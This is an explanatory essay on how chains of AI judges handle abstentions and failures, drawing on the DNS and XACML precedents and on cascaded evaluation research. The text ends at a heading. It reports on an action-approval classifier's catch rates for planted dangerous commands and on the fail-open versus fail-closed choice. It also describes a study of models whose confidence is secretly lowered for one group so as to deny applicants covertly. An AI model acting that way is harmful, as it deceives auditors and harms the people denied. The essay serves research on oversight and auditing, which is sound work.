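# Abstention and failure in chains of AI judges

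## What a judge can return and what a chain does next

An AI judge is an AI model that grades, compares or approves something a model or a person has produced. Developers often put several judges in a chain, where a program calls them one after another and a rule determines when to call the next. Suppose a model has answered a chemistry question and the program sends the answer to judge 1. If judge 1 returns "pass" or "fail", the program has a decision. But judge 1 may return "cannot tell", or it may return nothing because the call timed out. In either case, the program must call judge 2, leave the answer ungraded, or apply some default. "Cannot tell" and a timeout may not deserve the same treatment, and older systems that faced a similar choice settled it in opposite ways.

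### What judges are for, and why people chain them

Benchmarks need judges because free-form answers rarely match an answer key word for word. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists flexibility as a strength of model-based graders, but notes that their results vary from run to run and that they need calibration against human graders. Model judges can agree closely with people. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents know when not to act, uses a judge to label each response as an abstention or not. On 200 responses that three people had also labelled, the judge differed from the human majority four times, each time marking an abstention where the majority saw none.

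In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores given to its outputs. A judge can supply those scores, and the judge's mistakes then affect what the model learns as well as the reported results.

Judges also approve actions. Since August 14, 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has by default started new sessions on several subscription plans in a mode where a classifier checks the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. A benchmark loses one data point when a verdict is missing, but an agent's system still has to let the waiting command through (fail-open) or block it (fail-closed).

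People build chains partly to save money. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested chains in which a cheap decision model judges first and passes some cases to a large language model. On ELLIPSE, a set of scored student essays, a chain tuned on one half of the data beat the best language-model judge on the other half by 17.2 points, at 0.3% of its cost. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a chain could match the best language-model judge only by passing on every case, which saves no money, even with the threshold picked in hindsight.

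Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check with two stages. A fast filter decides whether to block an action, and a slower pass with written reasoning re-examines only what the filter flagged. The second pass cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% on ordinary traffic, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases. The second stage runs when the filter returns "block", regardless of the filter's confidence, so this kind of chain does not raise the question of what to do when a judge returns no verdict.

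The other reason for a chain is backup, since a single judge is no use while its provider is down.

### Verdict, abstention, failure

A *verdict* is a usable decision from the permitted set, such as pass, fail, A or B. An *abstention* occurs when a working judge declines to decide, either by saying so or because its *confidence* (a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely its verdict is to be right) is below a threshold. A *failure* is a call that yields no judgment because something broke, such as a timeout, an outage or output that no program can use. *Escalation* is passing a question to another judge after an abstention, and *failover* is passing it on after a failure. They are easy to confuse in a log because in both cases judge 2 receives a question that judge 1 did not settle.

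Several kinds of reply are hard to classify under this scheme. A tie is a verdict if the instructions permit ties. If they permit only A or B, "equally good" could count as an abstention or a breach of format. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) covers a related case, in which a judge may return "conflicting" when evidence points both ways. This reply is a finding about the evidence, which the paper distinguishes from uncertainty about which answer to give. A rule based only on confidence misses such cases because nothing in the judge's own signal marks them.

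Some replies are hard to classify as either abstentions or failures. A judge asked to grade an answer about poisons may refuse because of the subject. This resembles an abstention, since the judge is working and has declined to decide, but the reason may have nothing to do with doubt about the grade. Evaluation software still has to classify the refusal. An empty reply may come from a broken connection or from a model that used up its output allowance before it reached a conclusion. A judge told to answer in one word may instead write two paragraphs that weigh both sides and never commit. The parser treats this reply as broken output, though a person reading it would call it an abstention.

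The format can also make abstention impossible. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints the official judge prompts of AbstentionBench, a benchmark of whether models decline questions that they cannot answer. The judge that marks correctness must output a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", and the software allows only those two choices, so it must pick one even when it is unsure. The judge that detects abstention in other models is likewise limited to "yes" and "no", so it cannot abstain either. Anthropic instead advises giving the judge a way to abstain, such as an instruction to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information. A count of zero abstentions may therefore result more from the prompt than from the judge.

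### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a judge that sometimes withholds a verdict. *Coverage* is the share of questions that receive a verdict. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the questions that receive one. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, write both in terms of a selection function g, which equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. If ℓ is the loss from a verdict (1 if wrong, 0 if right) and E stands for the average over all questions, then

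coverage = E[g]  and  selective risk = E[ℓ · g] / E[g].

The table works this through for 100 questions, with invented figures.

| What happens | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge answers everything | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| It abstains on the 30 questions where it is least confident | 70 | 7 | 70% | 10% |
| It abstains on the 60 where it is least confident | 40 | 2 | 40% | 5% |
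| It never abstains, but 30 calls time out at random | 70 | 14 | 70% | 20% |

The second and fourth rows have the same coverage, so they would look the same on a dashboard that counted only missing verdicts. But the abstentions halved the error rate, while the timeouts did not change it. In the second row, 13 of the 30 verdicts the judge withheld would have been wrong, so its abstentions carried information about the questions. Random timeouts remove right and wrong verdicts at the same rate. Real timeouts are not always random, because a long answer takes longer to judge and may also be harder, so a timeout can carry some information too.

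### When a judge should abstain: Chow's rule

A judge can always lower its selective risk by answering fewer cases, until it answers only those it is sure of. Abstaining therefore needs a penalty. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) traces the trade-off between error and rejection to a 1970 paper by Chow, whose rule takes only a few lines to derive.

Let a wrong verdict cost 1, a right verdict cost 0 and an abstention cost c, where c lies between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the judge's top answer is right. Giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the judge is wrong with that probability. Abstaining costs c for certain. Abstention is cheaper when c < 1 − p, which is the same as

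p < 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the judge should abstain whenever p is below 0.8. At p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.3 for answering and 0.2 for abstaining, so the judge abstains. At p = 0.9, the expected penalty for answering falls to 0.1, so it answers. At p = 0.8, the two penalties are equal. If there are only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining never lowers the expected penalty when c is 0.5 or higher.

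With the same penalties and c = 0.2, answering all 100 questions in the table gives a total penalty of 20. Abstaining on 30 gives 7 for errors and 6 for abstentions, or 13. Abstaining on 60 is slightly too cautious, with 2 for errors and 12 for abstentions, or 14. If the 30 timeouts in the last row carry the same penalty as abstentions, that row gives 14 for errors and 6 for timeouts, the same total as answering everything.

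*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) applies the loss P(wrong) + c × P(abstain) to real judges. It compares one judge, a Qwen model, at temperature 0 (the least random setting) and temperature 1. Under the original decision rule, the lower temperature reduced wrong decisions by 12.8 percentage points and increased abstentions by 14.7 points. On those estimates, the change lowers the loss whenever c is below 0.872. The paper's error band supports an improvement only for c below 0.165, so at c = 0.2 the estimates favor the lower temperature, but the improvement is not established.

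Chow's rule assumes that p is accurate. A judge that reports 0.9 but is right only seven times in ten will answer many questions on which it should have abstained. The simple version also treats all errors as equally bad. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume instead that wrongly supporting a scientific claim is worse than wrongly refuting one, and that abstention carries no penalty. With c at zero, Chow's rule would have the judge abstain whenever it is less than certain, so they limit abstention with a constraint on coverage.

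In a chain, c also depends on what happens after judge 1 abstains. If the chain stops there, c is the loss from leaving the question open. If the question goes to judge 2, c is the cost of the second call plus the chance that judge 2 gets the question wrong. Say the call costs 0.05 on the same scale and judge 2 errs on a tenth of the questions it receives. Then c is 0.15, and the threshold for judge 1 rises from 0.8 to 0.85. So how often judge 1 should abstain depends on the rest of the chain.

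### Abstentions a judge states and abstentions a threshold imposes

Some judges abstain explicitly by returning "Unknown". Others return only a score, and separate software turns some of the scores into abstentions. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from the statistics library MAPIE, shows the second kind with simulated scores. Each score is the judge's probability that an answer is a hallucination, meaning that it contains claims its source does not support. The software labels an answer "not hallucinated" if the score is 0.40 or less and "hallucinated" if it is 0.50 or more, and abstains in between. On the test data, it abstained on 8.1% of answers, and 87.3% of its "hallucinated" verdicts were right, compared with 80.6% with a single cutoff at 0.40 and no abstentions.

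The two thresholds are chosen using a set of labelled examples, called the *calibration set*. Such methods can guarantee, for instance, that selective risk stays under a target with a stated probability. As Tan notes, the guarantee holds only for the calibrated configuration and for questions drawn in the same way as the calibration set, and it requires a fair amount of data. A judge that makes no errors in n independent trials has an error rate below roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence, so a bound of 1% requires about 300 examples without an error. A chain that switches to a different judge during an outage loses the guarantee unless the replacement has also been calibrated.

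The pipeline of Abdaljalil and colleagues can abstain in both ways. It checks a scientific claim piece by piece, and one of the labels it can give the evidence is "not enough information". A confidence threshold can then withhold any label, including that one, if the results of the checks are not strong enough.

The kind of abstention affects what the chain can do next. After an imposed abstention, the program still has the score and can change the threshold later without calling the judge again. A stated abstention leaves no score, but it may include a reason. If judge 1 reports that the reference answer is missing from the prompt, judge 2 will do no better with the same prompt.

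### Two older chains with opposite rules

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a machine. A program called a resolver queries a server for the address, and it usually has several servers to choose from. *Domain Concepts and Facilities* (Mockapetris, 1987) specifies how the resolver should handle each reply. If the reply answers the question or contains a name error (no such name exists), the resolver stores the result and returns it to the client. If the reply shows a server failure or "other bizarre contents", the resolver removes that server from its list and asks another. In a later example in the same standard, the resolver responds to a timeout by trying different servers, then other addresses of the same servers, and finally the addresses it has already tried.

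The standard requires the two outcomes to be kept separate. A resolver that cannot reach any server must not report that the name is absent, a mistake that "can wreak havoc when mail systems use the DNS". Mockapetris recommends that "temporary failure" always be one of the possible results. Wessels, Carroll and Thomas (2023), in *Negative Caching of DNS Resolution Failures*, keep the same distinction. A resolver may also cache the two outcomes for different lengths of time. In the 1987 example, a name error stays valid for a day, while the 2023 standard lets a resolver cache a failure for at most five minutes, since a server that is down may be back shortly.

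It also limits a resolver to three tries per server address over any one transport protocol, because failover at scale also causes problems. During Facebook's six-hour outage in October 2021, traffic to the servers behind .com and .net rose from 7,000 to 900,000 queries per second.

This is a weaker precedent than it looks for stopping at an abstention and failing over after a failure, because "no such name" corresponds to a judge's verdict rather than an abstention. It means that the server responsible for the domain has checked its records and the name is not there. Another server with the same records would give the same reply. Wessels and colleagues count it as a useful response, on a par with the data itself.

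The nearest thing in DNS to "I don't know" is the code REFUSED, which a server generally returns when asked about a domain it is not responsible for. A server for example.net may refuse a question about example.com. REFUSED is one of the conditions that lead to a resolution failure, and the resolver may try another server. A server may also reply with a referral, which names servers closer to the answer, and the resolver then asks those. On this reading, a resolver that gets an "I don't know" keeps asking other servers until it has an answer, which may be a negative one.

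The second precedent is the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), a standard from the industry body OASIS for deciding whether to grant a request for access, say to a patient's file. Each rule can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate, and a later OASIS draft keeps the same four results. Under the first-applicable method, the software evaluates the rules in their listed order. Permit or Deny ends the evaluation. If a rule does not match the request, it returns NotApplicable and the software moves on to the next one. If an error occurs, evaluation stops and the whole policy returns Indeterminate. Continuing past a rule that does not apply but stopping at an error is the reverse of what DNS does.

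Suppose rule 1 denies access to suspended accounts and rule 2 permits access to all staff. If the lookup of account status fails and the software skips to rule 2, a suspended employee gets in. Rule 2 cannot replace rule 1 because the two test different things. DNS servers for the same domain, by contrast, hold copies of the same records, so one can stand in for another. In some chains of judges, the second judge uses the same rubric as the first, like another DNS server, and failover to it is natural. In others, the second judge checks for something else, as the next access rule does, and moving on to it after a timeout leaves the first check undone.

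NotApplicable means that the rule's conditions do not hold for this request. Like a name error, it is a definite finding rather than an "I don't know". A judge that abstains has been asked a question within its remit but cannot tell whether the answer is right. Neither standard, then, has an exact equivalent of a judge's abstention.

XACML also has methods that ignore the distinction. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule returns Permit. Otherwise it returns Deny, whether the rules denied the request, did not apply or produced an error. OASIS recommends it particularly for the top level of a policy structure, where the system must return a definite answer. The opposite method, permit-unless-deny, permits every request that no rule denies.

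There are three views on what a chain of AI judges should do when a judge gives no verdict. One is that the chain should stop at an abstention and call another judge only after a failure, because only an abstention is a considered result. Another is that the chain should call another judge after an abstention, because that judge may be able to settle what the first judge could not. The last is that the chain should apply one rule to everything that is not a verdict, because neither an abstention nor a failure provides the decision the chain needs.

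## The case for stopping at an abstention

The case for stopping at an abstention is that the judge has already applied its instructions to the question and reported that it cannot choose. The chain should therefore record that result and end, or hand the question to a person. If the judge times out instead, the question remains unexamined, so the chain can call another judge without discarding a result.

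Suppose a judge must decide whether a chatbot's joke about a politician is offensive, and the rubric does not cover mild mockery. Judge 1 returns "cannot tell". The program then calls judge 2, which returns "pass", and records the joke as inoffensive. But judge 2 used the same incomplete rubric, so its "pass" is a guess about what the rubric's author wanted. If the chain had stopped, the author might have noticed the abstention and fixed the rubric. The strongest form of the argument is that abstentions tend to fall on questions with no settled answer, and that another judge's verdict on such a question hides the problem without solving it.

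### Human agreement on abstained questions

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for the first claim. The researchers took 600 random examples from ChatArena, a collection of user requests that each come with two chatbot responses. For each example, three to five annotators from a group of 21 who had passed a qualification test chose the better response. The researchers measured agreement as the share of an example's annotators who chose the more popular response. They then set their system of judges to agree with people at least 90% of the time, and compared the examples on which it gave a verdict with those on which it abstained.

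Agreement averaged 0.902 on the judged examples and 0.815 on the abstained ones, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 10⁻⁸). The researchers also checked whether the judges might simply have abstained when two responses were superficially alike. Abstained and judged examples did not differ significantly in the length ratio of the two responses (0.242 and 0.245) or in their word overlap (0.623 and 0.592).

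People did find the abstained examples harder to agree on, but 0.815 is still fairly high agreement. If annotators chose at random, the more popular response would get an average share of 0.75 with three annotators and about 0.69 with four or five. If every example had exactly three annotators, 0.815 would mean they were unanimous on about 44% of the abstained examples, compared with 71% of the judged ones. Many abstentions were probably on questions that people could answer fairly easily.

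Jung and colleagues measured each judge's confidence by prompting it several times, with a different set of example human choices each time, and treating disagreement among its answers as low confidence. They designed this measure to predict disagreement among people, and a judge's simple "Unknown" may not predict it as well. Their system was also a chain of three judges, and "abstained" appears to mean that all three declined. The finding is therefore better evidence for stopping after the last judge abstains than for stopping after the first does.

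Newer work finds a similar pattern when models can state their doubt. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models an "Unknown/Hard to Say" option and found that they were less certain on questions where human annotators agreed less. But for most models, the most common mismatch with an individual annotator was choosing this option when the annotator picked a side. The paper treats these mismatches as mild errors.

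### Rating indeterminacy and forced choice

A competent judge may be unable to choose because more than one rating seems reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a single rater may consider several ratings reasonable. This can happen when the item lacks context or the instructions don't fully define the property. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater may be sure of a different answer.

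Forced choice, where raters must select one option, hides this difference. Suppose ten people rate whether a comment is toxic, and five are sure it is while five are sure it isn't. Ten people rate a second comment, and all of them think either answer would be reasonable. If they must choose and do so at random, they may also split five to five. The two records are then identical, even though people disagree about the first comment and the second shows a gap in the instructions.

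Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters select every option that could reasonably apply, and call the selected options a *response set*. Under their model of how raters choose, they prove that forced choices reveal the distribution of response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that raters have instructions for what to do when several options fit. Adding a "Maybe" option to a yes-or-no question, with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable, fully specifies the task.

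The loss affects which judges people trust. Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, validating judges with forced choices sometimes selected one that performed as much as 30% worse than the judge selected with response sets. On the toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first with response sets but second to last with forced choices.

A chain that keeps calling judges until one returns "yes" or "no" is still making a forced choice, just over several calls. Stopping at an abstention preserves the information that both answers seemed reasonable. It also lets the person who will use the ratings make the decision, an approach Guerdan and colleagues favor. A content moderator, for example, may want to remove every comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, even if a typical rater would not call it toxic.

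However, their remedy is a better set of verdicts. Once "Maybe" is a permitted answer with a defined meaning, it counts as a verdict, and a chain would stop at it under any of the three views. Rating indeterminacy therefore supports stopping at an abstention mainly where the judge has no such label and "cannot tell" is the closest reply available.

### The Thai bar examination

The second claim is that another judge would not settle a contested question. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Twenty-six AI judges and three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council graded the same 15 essay answers. Each grader had the question, the official grading regulation, the official answer and the candidate's answer.

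The regulation grades answers on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion with "unusable" reasoning earns 0 to 1 point, and one with "good" reasoning earns 7 to 8. Three of the 15 answers reached the correct conclusion but did not cite the legal provision that the official answer treated as decisive. The regulation does not specify how much this omission matters. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave each of them between 6 and 8. All three examiners agreed that the conclusions were correct, so they differed only on how to classify the reasoning.

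On these three answers, 22 of the 26 AI judges had an average score in or near the range of the two more generous examiners. Three had averages between that range and the strict examiner's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came close to the strict examiner, though it gave one of the answers 5.5.

Stronger models did not favour the strict reading. Eight of the judges had also sat the exam, with their answers mixed in among those of 42 law students and practitioners. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8. As judges, they gave the three contested answers average scores of 6.0 and 6.5 respectively, so both sided with the majority. If judge 1 abstained on one of these answers, a stronger judge 2 would probably give the majority's reading as though the regulation required it.

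Some users would be content with that, since the majority reading is a defensible default. But passing the question on means adopting this default without anyone having decided to, and the strict reading disappears from the record. The study is also small, with only three contested answers, all from one question, and a "majority" of two people. The judges had to return a score, so nobody knows whether any would have abstained.

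Models can disagree on contested material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators who classified texts. The models agreed with a person about 89% of the time when two other people had agreed on the text, but only 66% of the time when those two had disagreed. The models also disagreed with each other much more on the texts that divided people, and most became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. On such texts, judge 2 may well return something new, but its verdict depends partly on which model the program calls and how the prompt is worded.

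Agreement between judges can also mislead. In an astronomy pilot, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured agreement with κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was about 0.6 between the models but only 0.17 to 0.26 between the models and a team of professionals. A second model's agreement with the first would therefore have been weak evidence of what the professionals thought. The human readers did not agree well either. A non-expert annotator reached at most 0.17 with anyone else, so a person is not automatically a better second judge.

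### Separating the verdict from the commitment

So far the judge has declined to choose, but *Cherry-pick Override* deals with judges that should decline and do not. One of its examples is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges could have answered "conflicting" but returned "refutes", with a mean confidence of 0.96.

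The paper proposes that the judges produce a verdict and a separate controller decide whether the system may commit to it. If the controller declines, the question enters a state called "no commit". The paper treats this state as an instruction for routing the question, not as a verdict on the claim. The application then asks a person, looks for more evidence or postpones the decision.

The paper tests the idea with a simple controller that makes two checks. First, a model breaks the claim into smaller claims and marks the evidence on each as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. If the evidence on any of them is mixed, the controller changes a one-sided verdict to "conflicting". Second, if the panel proposes a one-sided verdict with a mean confidence below a threshold, the controller returns "no commit". The tests used 285 fact-checking claims and another 250 constructed by joining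 supporting and refuting sources.

The controller's gains were small. On the 285 claims, both systems took a side about 28% of the time, and selective risk was 20.0% with the controller and 20.7% with a confidence threshold alone. The share of all claims on which the system wrongly took a side despite conflicting evidence was 4.6% with the controller and 5.6% with the threshold. The uncertainty intervals for both differences include zero, and which system has the lower selective risk depends on the exact coverage at which they are compared. The evidence that the two checks carry different information was stronger. Adding features of the evidence to confidence improved the ranking of one-sided verdicts by how likely they were to fall on claims with conflicting evidence, and the interval for that improvement excludes zero.

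The labels are uncertain as well. When two reviewers independently examined 20 claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with no claims in common. The test also ended at the controller, and nobody measured what happened to "no commit" questions afterward, so the experiment cannot show that a person would handle them better than another judge would. The proposal supports recording a non-commitment as a distinct outcome, but it does not establish whether the chain should stop there.

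The paper's retry procedure follows the rule that this view recommends, and is slightly stricter. The software repeated a request once if the connection failed, but never because of an unwanted verdict or an unreadable reply, so that retries would not select for particular outcomes. In the main run with four newer judges, 21 of 1,140 requests needed a retry, and all 21 then succeeded. One judge's refusal and one reply that said only "None" stayed in the results as non-commitments.

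### A veto for the weakest judge

Chains often begin with the cheapest and least capable judge, so if the chain stops whenever that judge abstains, that judge decides which questions get an answer. In one of Jung and colleagues' experiments on ChatArena, the chain started with Mistral-7B, a small model, and could pass questions on to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With a target of 85% agreement with people, the chain gave a verdict on 63.2% of comparisons. Mistral-7B supplied 23.7% of those verdicts, or about 15% of all comparisons. Stopping at its abstentions would have left the other 85% of comparisons without a verdict. Later judges settled more than half of those, and the chain's verdicts still agreed with people about 86% of the time.

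One reply is to put the strongest judge first. With a simpler method of choosing the threshold, GPT-4 alone covered 60.9% of the comparisons, nearly as many as the chain. But that method met the 85% target in only 54.4% of runs, compared with 91.0% for the chain, so the two coverage figures are not strictly comparable. Putting the strongest judge first also gives up much of the saving that led people to build the chain. Still, GPT-4's coverage shows that a stopping rule need not leave most questions open, though the number left open depends heavily on which judge can stop the chain.

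### The human queue

Jung and colleagues open with the task of evaluating a million pairs of responses, too many for people to practically do by hand. At the rates above, stopping when Mistral-7B abstains would send about 850,000 of those pairs to people. Even the full chain would leave about 368,000 for people to evaluate.

In a benchmark, most abstentions need no human decision. Developers can report coverage, have people review a random sample, and use what they find to repair the rubric. One clarification might settle thousands of similar cases. Sampling doesn't work when an agent is waiting for permission to run a command, because a person or a system has to decide immediately. People may decide badly. In Anthropic's test of command approval, the human testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands.

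Handing a contested question to a person also helps only if that person has the authority to settle it. In the Thai study, a chain that sent a contested answer to one examiner would get a 1 or a 7 depending on which examiner was on duty. The useful person to ask is someone who can decide what the regulation should mean, but there may be only one such person, and they may have little time.

### Abstention as a covert denial

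An abstention can also serve the interests of the institution that runs the judge. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away a certain group of applicants without openly rejecting them. Its model labels them "uncertain", and the lender puts them through a long review with extra demands until many give up. Regulators see few rejections. The paper shows that a model owner can lower the model's confidence for a chosen group while keeping the model accurate, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss the change. The paper does not report that any lender has done this.

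Stopping at abstentions makes such a scheme easier, because the "uncertain" label takes effect without a second opinion. But passing the question to a second judge is a weak defense if the same lender chooses that judge. Rabanser and colleagues propose an outside audit of confidence instead. If the model reports 60% confidence for some applicants but is right about 95% of them, it is underconfident, and an auditor can detect the gap by comparing confidence with accuracy on a set of reference cases. A cryptographic proof lets the auditor verify that the figures come from the model actually in use, without seeing its parameters.

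The audit works only if the reference cases include the affected group. It also needs a confidence score. If a judge returns only "Unknown", the auditor has no score to check and would instead have to compare how often the judge abstains on similar applicants from different groups.

### Which kinds of "I don't know" the argument covers

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) separates several reasons why a model that can abstain falls short of an ideal one. Some inputs are so ambiguous that even the best possible model would make errors on them. The model may be too weak to learn the right rule. It may also rank its answers badly, so that it abstains on questions it would have answered correctly and answers others that it gets wrong.

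The argument for stopping works well in the first case, where the rubric permits two readings. A stronger judge has no more information about which reading the rubric's author intended. The chain should record that the question is contested and, if someone needs a decision, ask a person who can make one.

The case for stopping applies only partly when evidence is missing. Calling another judge with the same incomplete prompt is pointless, which is consistent with that case. But the question may still have a definite answer, so the program should fetch the missing material and ask again, perhaps using the same judge. *Cherry-pick Override* distinguishes its two non-committal verdicts in this way. Further retrieval may resolve "insufficient", but it cannot resolve "conflicting" when both sides of the evidence are already in the prompt.

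The argument does not apply when a judge abstains because it is too weak to answer. A small model may return "cannot tell" when it cannot follow a chemical derivation that a larger model would check easily. Stopping there leaves an answerable question open. Many of Mistral-7B's abstentions in the ChatArena experiment were probably of this kind, since later judges could settle them and the chain still met its target for agreement with people.

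A bare "Unknown" does not distinguish these cases, and a score below a threshold gives even less information. The developer can ask the judge for a reason, such as "the rubric allows both answers", "the source is missing" or "I cannot check this step". The reason helps most when evidence is missing, because the program can check whether the source is there. It is less reliable for separating a contested question from a weak judge, because a judge that cannot follow a derivation may also be unable to tell whether the derivation is ambiguous.

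## The case for passing an abstention to another judge

An "I don't know" reflects the limits of the judge that returned it, and the question may still be answerable. Suppose a small model must check whether a chatbot named the right winner of a minor chess tournament in 1987. It never learned the name, so it returns "cannot tell". A larger model may know the answer, and the small model could find it with a web search. On this view, the chain should pass the question to a stronger or better-informed judge after an abstention, and leave it open only if the last judge abstains too.

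The design comes from question-answering systems. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent each query to a list of language models in turn and returned the first answer whose reliability score passed a threshold. They called this an LLM cascade, though cascades of simpler classifiers already existed.

Chains of judges built on this pattern seldom rely on a judge to write "Unknown". Almost all the evidence for passing questions on therefore comes from abstentions imposed by a threshold, and a judge that writes "Unknown" may abstain on different questions.

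### Cascaded Selective Evaluation

Jung and colleagues worked out this approach in the most detail. In their method, Cascaded Selective Evaluation, judges compare pairs of responses, and the user sets two numbers. The first, α, is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with the human majority among comparisons that receive a verdict. The second, δ, is the acceptable chance that calibration fails and the true disagreement rate exceeds α.

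The procedure starts with the cheapest judge. The program prompts it up to five times with varied examples and averages the probabilities it gives to each response. The higher average is the judge's confidence. If that confidence reaches a threshold λ, the verdict stands; otherwise, the judge abstains.

The program chooses λ using a calibration set, which held 500 comparisons in the ChatArena experiment. For each candidate λ, it counts how many comparisons the judge would decide and how many of those decisions would be wrong. A lucky sample can make a poor threshold look safe, so the program computes an upper bound on the error rate. This bound is the highest true error rate at which the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer is still at least δ.

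Take δ = 0.05 and suppose that a threshold accepts 59 calibration examples, all of them judged correctly. If the true error rate is R, the chance of seeing no errors in 59 examples is (1 − R)⁵⁹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

R = 1 − 0.05^(1/59) ≈ 0.0495.

The upper bound is just under 5%, so the threshold passes if the target is 5%. With 58 examples, the bound would be 5.03% and the threshold would fail. A single error among the 59 would raise the bound to about 7.8%, and it would then take 93 accepted examples in total to bring the bound back under 5%.

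The program repeats this for many thresholds, which would normally make it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. *Fixed-sequence testing* avoids the problem. The program starts with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step while the bound stays at or below α. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. The search can end on a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold it reaches passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. But the starting threshold must accept a fair number of examples. With ten accepted examples and no errors, the 95% bound is still about 26%, so a search that started there would end at once.

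When the first judge abstains, the program sends the same comparison to the next judge, which has its own threshold. If the last judge also abstains, the chain returns no verdict.

### Thresholds for several judges

An appendix to the paper explains how to set the later judges' thresholds. The program calibrates judge 1 first. It then removes from the calibration set every comparison that judge 1 would have decided, and calibrates judge 2 on the rest. It calibrates judge 3 on the comparisons that judge 2 leaves undecided. In use, judge 2 will receive only comparisons on which judge 1 abstained. These tend to be harder, so a threshold chosen on the full set could make judge 2 look more reliable than it will be.

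With three judges, the program calibrates each one at error level δ/3 instead of δ. The chain's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If judge 1 decides 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, and judge 2 decides 50 and gets 5 wrong, the chain is wrong on 10 of 150, or 6.7%, which lies between their rates of 5% and 10%. The chain can therefore miss its target only if at least one calibration has failed, and the chance of that is at most δ/3 + δ/3 + δ/3 = δ. The smaller error level requires more labelled data. With δ = 0.05 split three ways, a judge needs 80 error-free examples instead of 59 to bring its bound under 5%.

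The result is a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chain disagrees with people on no more than a share α of the questions it decides. This assumes that new questions resemble the calibration set. The guarantee doesn't ensure any particular coverage, because a chain that always abstained would satisfy it. It also applies only to the average over the questions the chain decides, so the chain could be much less reliable on, say, poems than on recipes.

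Calibration partly answers the worry that judge 2 will just guess where judge 1 abstained. Judge 2's verdict counts only if its equally confident verdicts have matched people's choices on questions that judge 1 left open. If nobody can settle such questions reliably, judge 2 should fail calibration on them and the chain should abstain, as the other view recommends. But calibration treats the human majority's choice as the right answer. On a question like the contested Thai bar answers, a chain could pass by predicting the majority's reading, and the record would still omit the minority's.

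### Coverage on ChatArena

The ChatArena chain described earlier, which decided 63.2% of comparisons, met its 85% target in 91.0% of 1,000 runs, each with a different random split between calibration and test data. That is close to the 90% guaranteed at δ = 0.1. Jung and colleagues also ran the three judges without calibrating the thresholds, accepting any verdict with a confidence of at least 0.85. That chain decided 79.7% of comparisons but met the target in only 0.3% of runs. The judges were overconfident, so the benefit of passing questions on depended on the calibration.

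The savings depend on the baseline. When each judge was prompted once, the chain decided 60.9% of comparisons and cost about 66% as much as sending every comparison to GPT-4. Prompting each judge five times raised the share decided only to 63.2% and cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison, though still less than asking GPT-4 five times. GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people only about 78% of the time, so it did not meet the 85% target.

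The last judge doesn't need to be very strong. With a lower target of 80%, a chain of Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5 decided 68.3% of comparisons at about 13% of GPT-4's cost. A chain that ended with GPT-4 decided 77.6% at about 22% of GPT-4's cost. Both met the target in roughly nine runs out of ten, so using weaker judges reduced coverage but not accuracy.

In a harder test, the calibration set and the test set contained responses from different chatbots. The chain still met its target in at least 90% of runs, but coverage fell to 55.4% at the 85% target and was 31.8% at a 90% target. All these judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the coverage figures are a poor guide to how often a chain of current models would reach a decision. The calibration procedure works the same way whichever models the chain uses.

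### The same judge with web evidence

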